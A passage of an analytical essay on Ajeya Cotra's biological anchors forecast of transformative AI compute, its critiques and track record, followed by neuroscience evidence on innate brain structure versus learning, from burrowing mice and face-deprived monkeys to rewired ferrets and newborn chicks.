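Cotra, who did not expect anyone to rerun evolution, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 architectures and algorithms. She divided her probability among six biological comparisons.

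| Anchor | Median FLOP | In human lifetimes (10²⁴ FLOP each) | Weight | Source of the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | 1,000 | 5% | Engineers design a learner almost as efficient as a child |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 10⁷ | 20% | Engineers scale up the networks they have |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10% | Training finds it in a compact space that engineers define |
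| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 30% | Engineers scale up the networks they have |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 15% | Engineers supply the network, and training finds an efficient way of learning |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10% | A search finds it from a nearly random start |

Cotra gave the last 10 per cent of the probability to the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough. The three neural-network anchors, which assume that the basic architecture already exists and only has to be scaled up, received 65 per cent in total.

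For those three and for the genome anchor, she calculated training computation as

F × H × K P^α.

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, which she set at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. *H* is the *effective horizon*, the length of experience that yields one useful piece of feedback. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and *α* describe how the number of pieces of feedback grows with *P*, with *α* at about 0.8 in her estimate. This is the nested search *N* × *c* described at the beginning, with *K P*^*α* trials that each take *F* × *H* operations.

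The neural-network anchors differ only in *H*. When the median *H* is 32 seconds, the model learns mostly from quick feedback, as when it predicts text. For a median of a year, Cotra imagined training that rewards a model for picking up new skills over months, as natural selection rewarded our ancestors. In this second case, training searches for a learning algorithm, although people choose the network that runs it.

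The genome anchor makes the same assumption but searches a smaller space. Cotra set *P* at 750 million, one parameter for every byte of the human genome, and *H* at about five years. One trial then takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the computation in a human lifetime, and her median implies about two billion trials. Shulman and Bostrom mention a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth, so a search with two billion trials would still be far more efficient than evolution was.

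Byrnes objected that trials this long are too slow to guide a search. Cotra's long-horizon scenarios avoid some of the delay by running the model at thousands of steps a second, much faster than a person lives, though someone would still have to provide experience at that speed.

She doubted that researchers could soon design a model as compact as a genome. Such a model would perform more than ten million operations per second for each parameter, compared with at most about a thousand in ordinary networks. It would have some 400,000 times fewer parameters than the network she expected to need, but the genomic-bottleneck experiments achieved at most about 3,500-fold compression. Even if engineers found a suitable encoding, nobody knew whether gradient descent could search it.

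Cotra also tested the hypothesis using mice, which have genomes about the same size as ours but much smaller brains. It therefore implied that training a model to learn a new video game in an hour would have cost only about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models without success, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor. She still gave it 10 per cent weight, mainly because of a looser reading in which an ordinary network might learn most things from short feedback, and the genome might indicate how much it has to learn from long experience.

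### One lifetime and the largest training runs

Cotra took 32 years, or about a billion seconds, as the time a person needs to reach full productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that makes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

She did not expect engineers to match this, so she set the median for the lifetime anchor a thousand times higher. One reason was that existing systems needed far more data than a person does. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Engineers would also have to supply what a baby inherits, either by hand or through extra training. The third reason was that human products tend to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, and training is more like making a product than running it.

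Her main argument against the lifetime anchor was that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, some rich company would already have trained a transformative model. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and treated figures up to 10²⁷ as less likely. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and pushed its median up to about 10²⁸.

Training runs have since reached that region. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate was for xAI's model Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI estimated took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Later runs have probably been larger. Grok 4's training took about 500 times the computation in a human lifetime, but a developer would have had to repeat it about 200 trillion times to match the evolution anchor, Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used.

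If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years. At 3.6-fold a year, the growth in computing power that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI, they would take about 26 years. Either rate would have to last much longer than seems possible. If hardware keeps getting ten times cheaper every 6.7 years, as in Shulman and Bostrom's figures, it would supply three of the 14 orders of magnitude needed in 20 years. Most of the other eleven would have to come from spending. If all eleven did, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 quintillion, about 100,000 times what the world produces in a year.

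Energy sets a similar limit. Leading AI chips of the mid-2020s perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule. To complete 10⁴¹ operations in a year, they would need nearly 20,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Chips will improve, but a literal rerun would require either enormous improvements or a much better way to search.

### Simulating a world as well as its animals

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only brains. Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that it leaves out the compute needed to simulate an environment. He could not say how large the omission was but thought it might be many orders of magnitude. He concluded that the evolution anchor deserves less confidence.

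If simulating the environment took as much computation as simulating the nervous systems, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the total would only double. Spread over the Earth's surface, the environment's share would be about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s per 100 square metres, roughly what a good graphics card can do and enough for quite detailed scenery. But it would leave only 10,000 FLOP/s for each nematode's surroundings. If simulating realistic soil took 10¹¹ FLOP/s per worm, the total would rise to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

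Cotra expected an environment to take much less computation than the agent that learns in it. This is reasonable for text or a simple game, but less obviously so for worms in soil. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the environment most like nature would be the best one for evolving intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly, and a short test might reveal an organism's ability with far less computation than simulating its whole life. They also considered using robots, which don't need simulated physics, but robots operate in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

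The highest estimate is 10⁶⁰ FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. It comes from one of the main criticisms of the anchor collected in Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, and would replace Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list Sempere's numbers as an addition of between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If those are totals, they are negligible beside 10⁴¹, which is hard to reconcile with Sempere's worry about many orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt hoped to improve on Sempere's estimate, but gave up after about 15 hours of looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligent life.

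The researcher Ege Erdil used thermodynamics to try to avoid the problem. Life on Earth runs on sunlight, and physics sets a minimum energy for each step of computation, known as Landauer's limit. Erdil estimated that the Earth could have computed at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was too high, because living things compute much less efficiently than physics allows. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using that of the whole body. They offered the lower figure as a better upper bound than Cotra's.

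The method they describe does not seem to produce these numbers. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 1.7 × 10³³ joules over 10¹⁶ seconds. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the sunlight would power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, a million times their figure. Unless they had a reason to count less than a millionth of the sunlight, the calculation does not justify lowering Cotra's estimate.

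Erdil also argued that the anchor should allow for the observation selection effect, since we could only observe a history in which intelligence evolved, however lucky that may have been. He put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude, equivalent to rerunning evolution on a million Earths. Cotra's count begins with the first neurons, so it excludes much of the possible luck, which came earlier. The intelligence of octopuses and crows suggests that the next stretch of evolution was not especially lucky either. Neither point covers the last step to human intelligence, where a correction could still apply.

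### How much of evolution's work was waste

The objections so far raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, but Shulman and Bostrom list reasons to lower it. Natural selection often works against intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It also gets stuck on designs that no small change improves, whereas a person would notice the problem and try something else. An engineer could also arrange a series of gradually harder tests.

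Cotra adds that the number of animals depended on how many the environment could feed, not on how many would make the search most efficient. Fitness was also a noisy signal of intelligence, since a clever animal could still be killed by a falling branch.

Shulman and Bostrom said the total saving was unknown but might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. On the corrected range, saving 5 orders of magnitude leaves at least 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Saving 25 leaves between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single modern AI chip could do the low end in about a minute, and the high end is close to the compute used to train Grok 4.

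Past AI systems suggest that engineers can use far less computation than evolution did on particular tasks. On Cotra's figures, all of AlphaStar's training took less computation than the world's nervous systems performed in one second. She reasons that if engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. This comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' advantage, because AlphaStar mastered one game with an architecture that people had designed, whereas evolution had to produce a body and a nervous system that could survive. But the gap is so large that some of the advantage probably carries over to building general intelligence.

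Cotra still left the evolution anchor at 10⁴¹, although she knew of improvements that seemed easy. She called this "an easy fudge" to make up for what she had omitted, such as the evolution of neurons' precursors and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the anchor deserved a weight of only 3 per cent because he considered evolutionary algorithms so inefficient.

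### A space of designs to search

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a different kind of objection from Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's forecast. Lin says that rerunning evolution requires an environment, a way to connect artificial brains to it through something like bodies, and a space of possible architectures comparable to the one evolution explored. She didn't expect the environment to be a technical obstacle. The space of architectures is harder, because a search can't find a design outside the space it covers, however much computation it uses.

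Evolution had such a space because earlier evolution had already organised the genome. A mutation changes a gene, the gene changes how an embryo grows, and often the resulting animal still works, with slightly longer legs or a few more neurons. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's argument that this organisation was itself a valuable achievement for later evolution. Most of it is older than neurons, so Cotra starts counting too late to include it. Her baseline is a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells, and she assumes that some way of turning mutations into better nets already exists.

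Cotra considered the possibility that training could not find a transformative model at any affordable scale, because gradient descent might always get stuck in one of the many poor solutions. She saw no strong reason to expect this, since simple versions of the method had already produced many kinds of useful behaviour, and the abilities missing in 2020 might only need larger networks. She thought it 80 per cent likely that existing architectures would suffice with no more computation than the long-horizon anchor requires.

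Lin's objection therefore also applies to the neural-network anchors, but less severely, because people have already built a space of networks in which training finds language skills and a good deal of reasoning. Nobody has built a design space in which blind selection reliably finds brains. For a literal rerun, that may be a bigger obstacle than the missing computation, because money alone can't buy such a space.

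### Yudkowsky's rejection and Karnofsky's answer

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors altogether, in an essay that calls them "the trick that never works". According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors themselves and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the day, but people could build one in 1920. He thought that if the existing approach to AI would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first.

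When Yudkowsky did compare AI training with biology, he put it somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, according to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate. In this comparison, evolution is blind chance that eventually finds something good, and childhood is an intelligent mind learning as much as it can from each experience. New ideas would move AI away from evolution and towards childhood. Most of the weight in Cotra's table also lies between the two, so the main disagreement is over whether anyone can put a useful number on the position.

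Holden Karnofsky, who then led Cotra's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI will be developed. She had not predicted that anyone would build AI by following one of the anchors. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky used the method to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive rather than to predict a specific date.

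This defence works fairly well for the lower anchors but less well for the evolution anchor. Using 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper limit assumes that a search of that size would work, and Lin's point about the missing design space and Sempere's about the missing environment both cast doubt on that. Cotra herself gave a 10 per cent chance that it would not work, and said that 25 per cent would be defensible. The anchor is therefore a soft limit, but it does show that anyone who expects AI to need more computation than all the nervous systems in history has to explain why, given how much engineers have already achieved with less than one second's worth of that computation.

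### How the forecast has held up

Cotra combined the anchors with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier summary, the result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's forecasting method worked well but produced a poor date. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and Cotra came close on how fast spending would rise and prices would fall. But she and Tom Davidson, who published an updated model in 2023, expected *effective* computation, which combines hardware with better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox's later review puts the growth at 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved far faster than Cotra had estimated from a single paper on image recognition. When Crox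 put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

The evolution anchor contributed little to this error. By Alexander's account, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor for a human-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date. He quotes the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.

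It is also too early to say that the date was wrong. Alexander compares it with current forecasts of AGI, which could also be wrong. Cotra's forecast is for transformative AI, which would raise the world's economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. That has not happened, and it might come years after a system that some people would call AGI. Correcting one input afterwards also does not prove that the model would have worked in 2020, because a forecaster who got a surprisingly early date then might have changed another input.

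The anchors are now easier to test, but they need adjusting because they describe how much computation would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as Crox's numbers imply, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ in 2020. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median, and no transformative model has appeared, so the low weight Cotra gave this anchor looks right. If this adjusted figure grows 10.7-fold a year, training would pass the short-horizon median of 10³¹ around 2027 and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ around 2030. The same calculation gives 2037 for the evolution anchor, but that date is unreliable because better ways to train language models don't make worms or soil any easier to simulate.

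Cotra's *H* measures how much experience a model needs for each piece of feedback in training, not how long a task it can do afterwards. Alexander confuses the two. He thinks the short-horizon anchor has already failed because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of AGI. But a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can then work for hours fits Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, in which skills learned from quick feedback carry over to longer tasks. Developers also train models on long tasks directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the ability comes from each kind of training. To the extent that the skills do carry over, training needs fewer of the lifetime-long trials that make an outer search so demanding.

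## What brains show about innate structure and learning

Cotra's lifetime anchor assumes that engineers can supply most of what a baby inherits, so it matters how much a baby inherits. Biologists study this by depriving a young animal of an experience and seeing whether the ability that normally follows still appears. They can also give part of a brain an input it doesn't normally receive.

### Abilities that need little practice

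Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface. Their close relatives, deer mice, dig one short tunnel. In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice* (2017), Metz, Bedford and colleagues swapped pups between the species so that each pup grew up with parents of the other species. Eight of the 16 fostered oldfield mice dug an escape tunnel, compared with 22 of the 53 that grew up with their own parents. No fostered deer mouse dug one.

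The pups therefore don't learn the design from whoever raises them. Laboratory-born mice that have never touched soil also dig the burrow typical of their species, as Hoekstra and Robinson (2022) report in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, so they don't learn it by playing in soil either. Oldfield mice dug their first burrows about ten days before deer mice did. Faster maturation doesn't explain the difference, because deer mice of the same age were bigger and ran farther on a wheel. Fostering can't exclude influences from the womb, but breeding experiments point to genes. Among second-generation hybrids, one stretch of DNA accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in adults' burrow length.

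The mice may inherit something simpler than a blueprint. Nearly all the pups of both species scratched at the soil, and Metz and colleagues suggest that the genetic difference may affect how strongly a mouse wants to burrow. A stronger urge could explain earlier and longer digging, but it doesn't explain the escape tunnel as easily. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* attributes tunnel length and the escape tunnel to separate changes, at only a handful of places in the genome. Those changes modified an existing ability to dig, so their small number doesn't show how much information the whole behaviour requires.

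Rats provide an example closer to general intelligence. A *place cell* is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Together, these cells form a map. Zador cites recordings in which a map emerged when pups first explored an open space outside the nest. In *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*, Muessig, Hauser and colleagues (2016) found that from day 16 after birth, the cells formed a new pattern in an unfamiliar place. In a familiar place, the old pattern returned even when some cues were missing. A pup therefore doesn't need weeks of exploration to develop the ability to map places, although it has to learn the map of each one.

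The pups already had some experience, however. According to *Vestibular activity and cognitive development in children*, they first leave the nest around day 10 or 11 and open their eyes on day 15. Vision doesn't seem essential for at least one part of the system, the *head direction cells*, which fire when the head points in a particular direction. *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit* describes recordings from 21 pups. In a box 20 centimetres wide, these cells were about as common on day 13, before the eyes opened, as on days 17 to 21. Touch, smell and the pup's own movements could still have helped to organise them.

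Psychologists can't deprive human babies of experience for an experiment, so they measure how long babies look at things. Babies often look longer at what is new or unexpected. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke uses such results to argue for *core knowledge*, a small set of inborn systems for representing objects, agents, number and places. In 1983 she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies lost interest, they saw either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. They looked longer at the pieces, which suggests that they had perceived one rod behind the block.

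Four-month-olds have had little practice at handling objects, so handling is unlikely to have taught them this, but they have had four months to look around. When other researchers later gave newborns the test, they looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen only two pieces before. The evidence for an inborn sense of number is better. In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues played sequences of syllables to babies about two days old. The babies looked longer at pictures with as many shapes as a sequence had syllables, at least when the matching and non-matching numbers differed by a factor of three. They had had little time to learn how the number of sounds they hear relates to the number of shapes they see, but the sense of number they showed is very rough.

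An ability can be inborn without being hard to learn. Zador imagines two species that are equally capable as adults. One has 98 per cent of its mature ability at birth, while the other has 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and breed sooner. This is the kind of selection pressure behind the Baldwin effect. An AI developer can wait for training to finish, so doesn't have to build in an ability that was inborn only because young animals needed it quickly.

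### Monkeys that grew up without faces

The sharpest disagreement about what deprived animals can do concerns faces. For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. He reported that they then preferred photographs of human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of either species apart. After a month of seeing only one species' faces, they were selectively good at telling those apart. On this account, monkeys are born with a general sensitivity to faces, which experience then narrows.

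Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They wore welders' masks while raising three macaques by hand, and gave the monkeys toys and plenty of attention so that only faces were missing. By 200 days, normally raised monkeys had stable *face patches*, areas of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. The deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent face responses or none, but their areas for hands, bodies and scenes formed in roughly the usual places. In pictures with both faces and hands, the four normal monkeys looked more at the faces and the three deprived ones looked more at the hands.

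This experiment rules out the idea that face patches develop whether or not a monkey sees faces. It doesn't rule out the possibility that monkeys are born with face patches that wither without use, though Arcaro and colleagues reply that this theory is almost impossible to test. They also point out that the deprived monkeys' preference for faces in Sugita's study was not statistically significant. That weakens his conclusion, but with so few animals, a non-significant result doesn't show that the monkeys had no preference.

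The two studies might be compatible with an early preference for faces that disappears if monkeys don't see any. Arcaro and colleagues didn't show their deprived monkeys pictures of faces until the monkeys were at least 90 days old. The review *Face processing in animal models* cites experiments on three-week-old macaques as support for a coarse inborn representation of faces. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) accept that newborn primates prefer to look at face-like images, but don't think this requires a face area prepared by evolution.

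Arcaro and Livingstone propose that newborns have a map of the visual scene. Throughout the visual system, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and this arrangement is present at birth. Neurons that cover the centre of gaze respond more strongly to small, curved shapes, while those that cover the edges of the visual field respond more strongly to long, straight ones. When an infant looks directly at faces, this repeatedly stimulates the central part of the map, and connections there become specialised for faces. The same process can produce areas for things too recent to have influenced the brain's evolution. They mention an area for text in people who can read, and areas that respond to Pokémon characters in people who played the game a great deal as children.

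Their account explains less well why people blind from birth also have areas in the temporal lobe that respond to particular categories, including faces, when information arrives through other senses. These people have the inborn map but have never looked at anything, so looking can't be the only process that determines where the area for a category develops.

### Sight through the auditory cortex

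A more radical test of a general learner is to change the input to part of the brain. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that the auditory cortex of these ferrets developed groups of neurons that respond most strongly to edges at the same angle, which are typical of the primary visual cortex. Connections within the auditory cortex also came to resemble those of visual cortex.

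To find out how the ferrets used this input, researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the animals to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound, then presented a light that reached only the rewired side (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). The ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if auditory cortex treats every input as sound.

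*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the follow-up. Damaging the normal visual pathway made little difference to the rewired ferrets' responses to light, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex nearly abolished those responses. The ferrets were therefore using their auditory cortex for vision. They could also use it to tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though less sharply than with a normal visual pathway.

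However, the auditory tissue in this experiment had an inborn general layout, even though its visual input was new. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that rewiring changed the connections between the two halves of the auditory cortex, but not the projections from the thalamus to the cortex. The auditory thalamus also contains a chemical gradient that guides the incoming visual fibres into place. The experiment covers only one sensory area taking over from another.

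The case for extending the result to the rest of the cortex comes from anatomy. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, repeats one basic circuit and that areas differ mainly in what they are connected to. Most of the sheet has six layers and similar kinds of neurons. But the fourth layer, which receives much of the input from the senses, is thick in primary visual cortex and barely visible in motor cortex. Neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex also receive many more connections than those in primary visual cortex. Anatomy alone can't show whether such differences are different settings of one learning algorithm, like the widths of layers in an artificial network, or mean that the areas compute different things.

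Neuron counts suggest that evolution could scale up an existing brain design a long way. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted cell nuclei in samples of dissolved brain tissue and found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cortex. Among primates, a brain with twice as many neurons is about twice as heavy, whereas among rodents it is about three times as heavy. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human brain lies close to the primate trend, so Herculano-Houzel calls it a scaled-up primate brain.

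This rules out one way the human brain could be exceptional, which is by having far more neurons than expected for a primate brain of its size. It doesn't show that size explains human intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and only about 5.6 billion are in the cortex. A neuron count also can't reveal a small change in wiring or learning that had large effects. Zador relies on a separate observation, that nobody has found a fundamental neurobiological principle in the human brain that is missing from a mouse's. Both findings make it more plausible that the last stage of evolution mostly enlarged what was already there, but neither would reveal principles that are still unknown.

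### One part that learns and another that rewards

A general learner still needs goals. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes distinguishes the neocortex from a subsystem that calculates rewards. The neocortex receives sensations and rewards, builds a predictive model, and chooses actions that should lead to high reward. In later essays, Byrnes estimates that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply most of the inborn drives. By "from scratch" he means that these parts start with an architecture and a learning rule but no useful content.

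Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who has developed similar ideas, argued with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording in 2016 that the brain may use different inborn training objectives in different areas and at different stages of development. They thought that these objectives work within specialised structures that evolution had already matched to particular problems.

Such a division can reconcile inborn behaviour with a general-purpose cortex. A mouse that inherits a strong urge to dig, for example, might develop much of its burrowing behaviour without a cortex specialised for burrowing. But the proposal needs a way for inborn drives to attach to learned concepts. A genome can't easily attach a reward to the neurons that represent a friend or a hand, because those representations form after birth and differ between brains.

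Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) built a computer model that shows one way round this problem. To help it learn to find hands in video without labelled examples, as infants do, they built in a detector for one simple event.

1. The detector fires when a moving patch of the image reaches a stationary object and the object then moves or changes.
2. Hands cause many such events, so most of the patches that set off the detector show hands.
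3. A learning algorithm uses these patches as training examples and finds out what hands look like.
4. The program can then recognise a hand that isn't moving, which the inborn detector could not do.
5. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so hands in turn provide examples from which the program can learn where a person is looking.

The inborn signal can be quite unreliable. Let *s* be 1 when the detector fires and 0 when it doesn't, and let *v* be the learner's prediction of *s* when it sees a certain shape. After each sighting, the learner corrects its prediction by a small fraction, η, of the error:

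v ← v + η(s − v).

Over many sightings, the learned prediction *v* settles near the average of *s*. Suppose the detector fires on 30 per cent of sightings of a hand but only 1 per cent of sightings of a cup without a hand. Then *v* settles near 0.3 for hands and 0.01 for cups. The detector misses most hands, yet *v* is 30 times higher for a hand than for a cup. A drive to watch hands could then use *v* instead of *s*, and would also work for still hands.

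The face-deprived monkeys fit this pattern well. They had never seen a keeper's face, but they had often seen gloved hands handle things, and they looked at hands. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that infants may start with a tendency to attend to movement, learn which things matter through reinforcement, and develop specialised areas for what they look at. That sequence needs an inborn signal and an inborn map, but no inborn concept of a face or a hand. The experiment did not isolate the signal, so it doesn't establish that infants learn this way.

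Surveys of cell types provide indirect evidence for the division. In 2023 Zizhen Yao and colleagues published an atlas of the mouse brain that sorted about four million cells into some 5,300 groups by which genes were active in them. Upper parts of the brain, such as the cortex, had relatively few types of neuron, which differed markedly from one another, while lower parts, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, had many more types that were more alike. Marblestone thinks this pattern is to be expected if the cortex repeats a general learning circuit and the lower parts contain many separately specified drives.

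The atlas may show so many cell types in the lower brain simply because that region has many jobs. The hypothalamus regulates temperature, hormones, hunger and sleep, and each of these may need its own kinds of neuron, whether or not those neurons train the cortex. The number of types also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. And a few cell types can still form very specific circuits, since genes can control where neurons grow and what they connect to. The atlas makes a complicated inborn reward system plausible but provides little evidence about whether the cortex starts without useful content.

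### A cortex with its own plan

Makin and Krakauer think the cortex never has the freedom that the rewiring experiments seem to show. They count a change as reorganisation only if an area receives a new input and performs a computation it doesn't normally perform, and that computation matters for behaviour. They say the behavioural test of the ferrets required them only to detect light, not to use the new sensitivity to angles. Auditory cortex may therefore have applied an ordinary detection process to an unusual input. The ferrets could also distinguish stripes, which goes somewhat beyond detection but doesn't prove that they relied on the new groups of neurons.

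A study of mice supports the view that damaged brains mostly strengthen connections they already had. Each large whisker has its own cluster of neurons in the cortex, called a barrel. After a small stroke destroyed one barrel, no additional neurons in neighbouring barrels began responding to that barrel's whisker. Neurons that already responded to the whisker became more responsive, but only when researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it. Because the barrels had developed normally before the damage, the study is better evidence about recovery than about what a newborn cortex could have learned.

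Genes also determine where the main cortical areas lie. Arcaro and Livingstone describe gradients of molecules that position visual, auditory and motor cortex, and others that orient the map within each area. Disrupting the genes behind this pattern distorts the layout of the cortex, whereas changing sensory input mostly alters what neurons within the layout respond to. They suspect, however, that the higher areas form by a general rule, in which each map sends connections to the neighbouring cortex and produces a mirror image of itself there. This process would repeat without a special plan for every area.

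Much of the dispute over reorganisation matters little to an engineer, because one design served two senses either way. Auditory cortex may have changed its computation to handle vision, which would make it a very flexible learner, or the same computation may already suit both sound and sight. Makin and Krakauer note that the ferret researchers favoured the second explanation, that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Makin and Krakauer's argument is more damaging to the idea that this design extends to language or planning, since the ferret experiments provide no evidence about those.

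### What there would be to copy

If most of the cortex runs one general algorithm, engineers need to find that algorithm or an equally good one, but they can ignore most of what else evolution produced, such as the heartbeat and the fear of spiders. Byrnes expects people to design something like the cortical learner, ignore the rest of the brain, and add their own reward functions, starting with whatever is easy and changing it by trial and error. The rewired ferrets and the uniformity of the cortex support this route by suggesting that such an algorithm may exist, but they don't show how hard it is to discover.

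The search is harder if human learning also depends on the right rewards. A baby that attends to hands, voices and other people's gaze gets much more useful experience than one that stares at the wall. Engineers would then need signals that direct a learner towards useful experience, and nobody has a complete list of the ones people inherit. A single signal can be very simple, as the hand detector shows, but testing a whole set is harder because the effects of a bad combination might not appear until the learner has grown up. Developers can avoid part of this search by choosing the training data or labelling the hands in it.

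If each area of the cortex has its own inborn computation, engineers would have to copy much more from the brain. One widely used map, published in 2016, divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. In the worst case, engineers would have to understand 180 designs and the connections between them. Zador's proposal to derive wiring principles from real brains would then look much more attractive than searching for a single algorithm. The genome is too small to specify every connection in those areas, but it could still contain a different rule for each area.

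The deprivation studies give little reason to expect the worst case. They show that maps, an early sense of direction and a few strong urges are inborn, while knowledge of particular places, faces and symbols comes from experience. Convolutional networks already copy one important inborn feature, the local connections of the visual maps. But the recordings from rat pups don't show how much special wiring the hippocampus needs to map a new place so quickly.

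## Networks and young learners given the same experience

Biologists can control what a young animal sees but not what it inherits, whereas researchers can choose both for an artificial network. If a network with little built-in structure is given the same experience as a newborn and learns the same thing, then any further structure the newborn inherits isn't necessary for that task. The newborn may still use that structure, and may learn faster because of it.

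A network's failure is harder to interpret. The network may lack inherited structure, it may have a worse learning algorithm, or its experience may have differed from the newborn's in an important way. For example, a child chooses where to look and can ask questions, while most networks learn from a fixed recording.

### Chicks that had seen one object

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University works with newborn chicks because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. The researchers hatched chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with two display walls. For the first week, the chick saw a single virtual object rotating through 60 degrees. In the second week, one wall showed that object from a new range of angles and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, so a trial counted as correct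 if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The test is hard because turning one of these objects can change the image more than replacing it with the other object does. The chicks still did well on all 11 new ranges.

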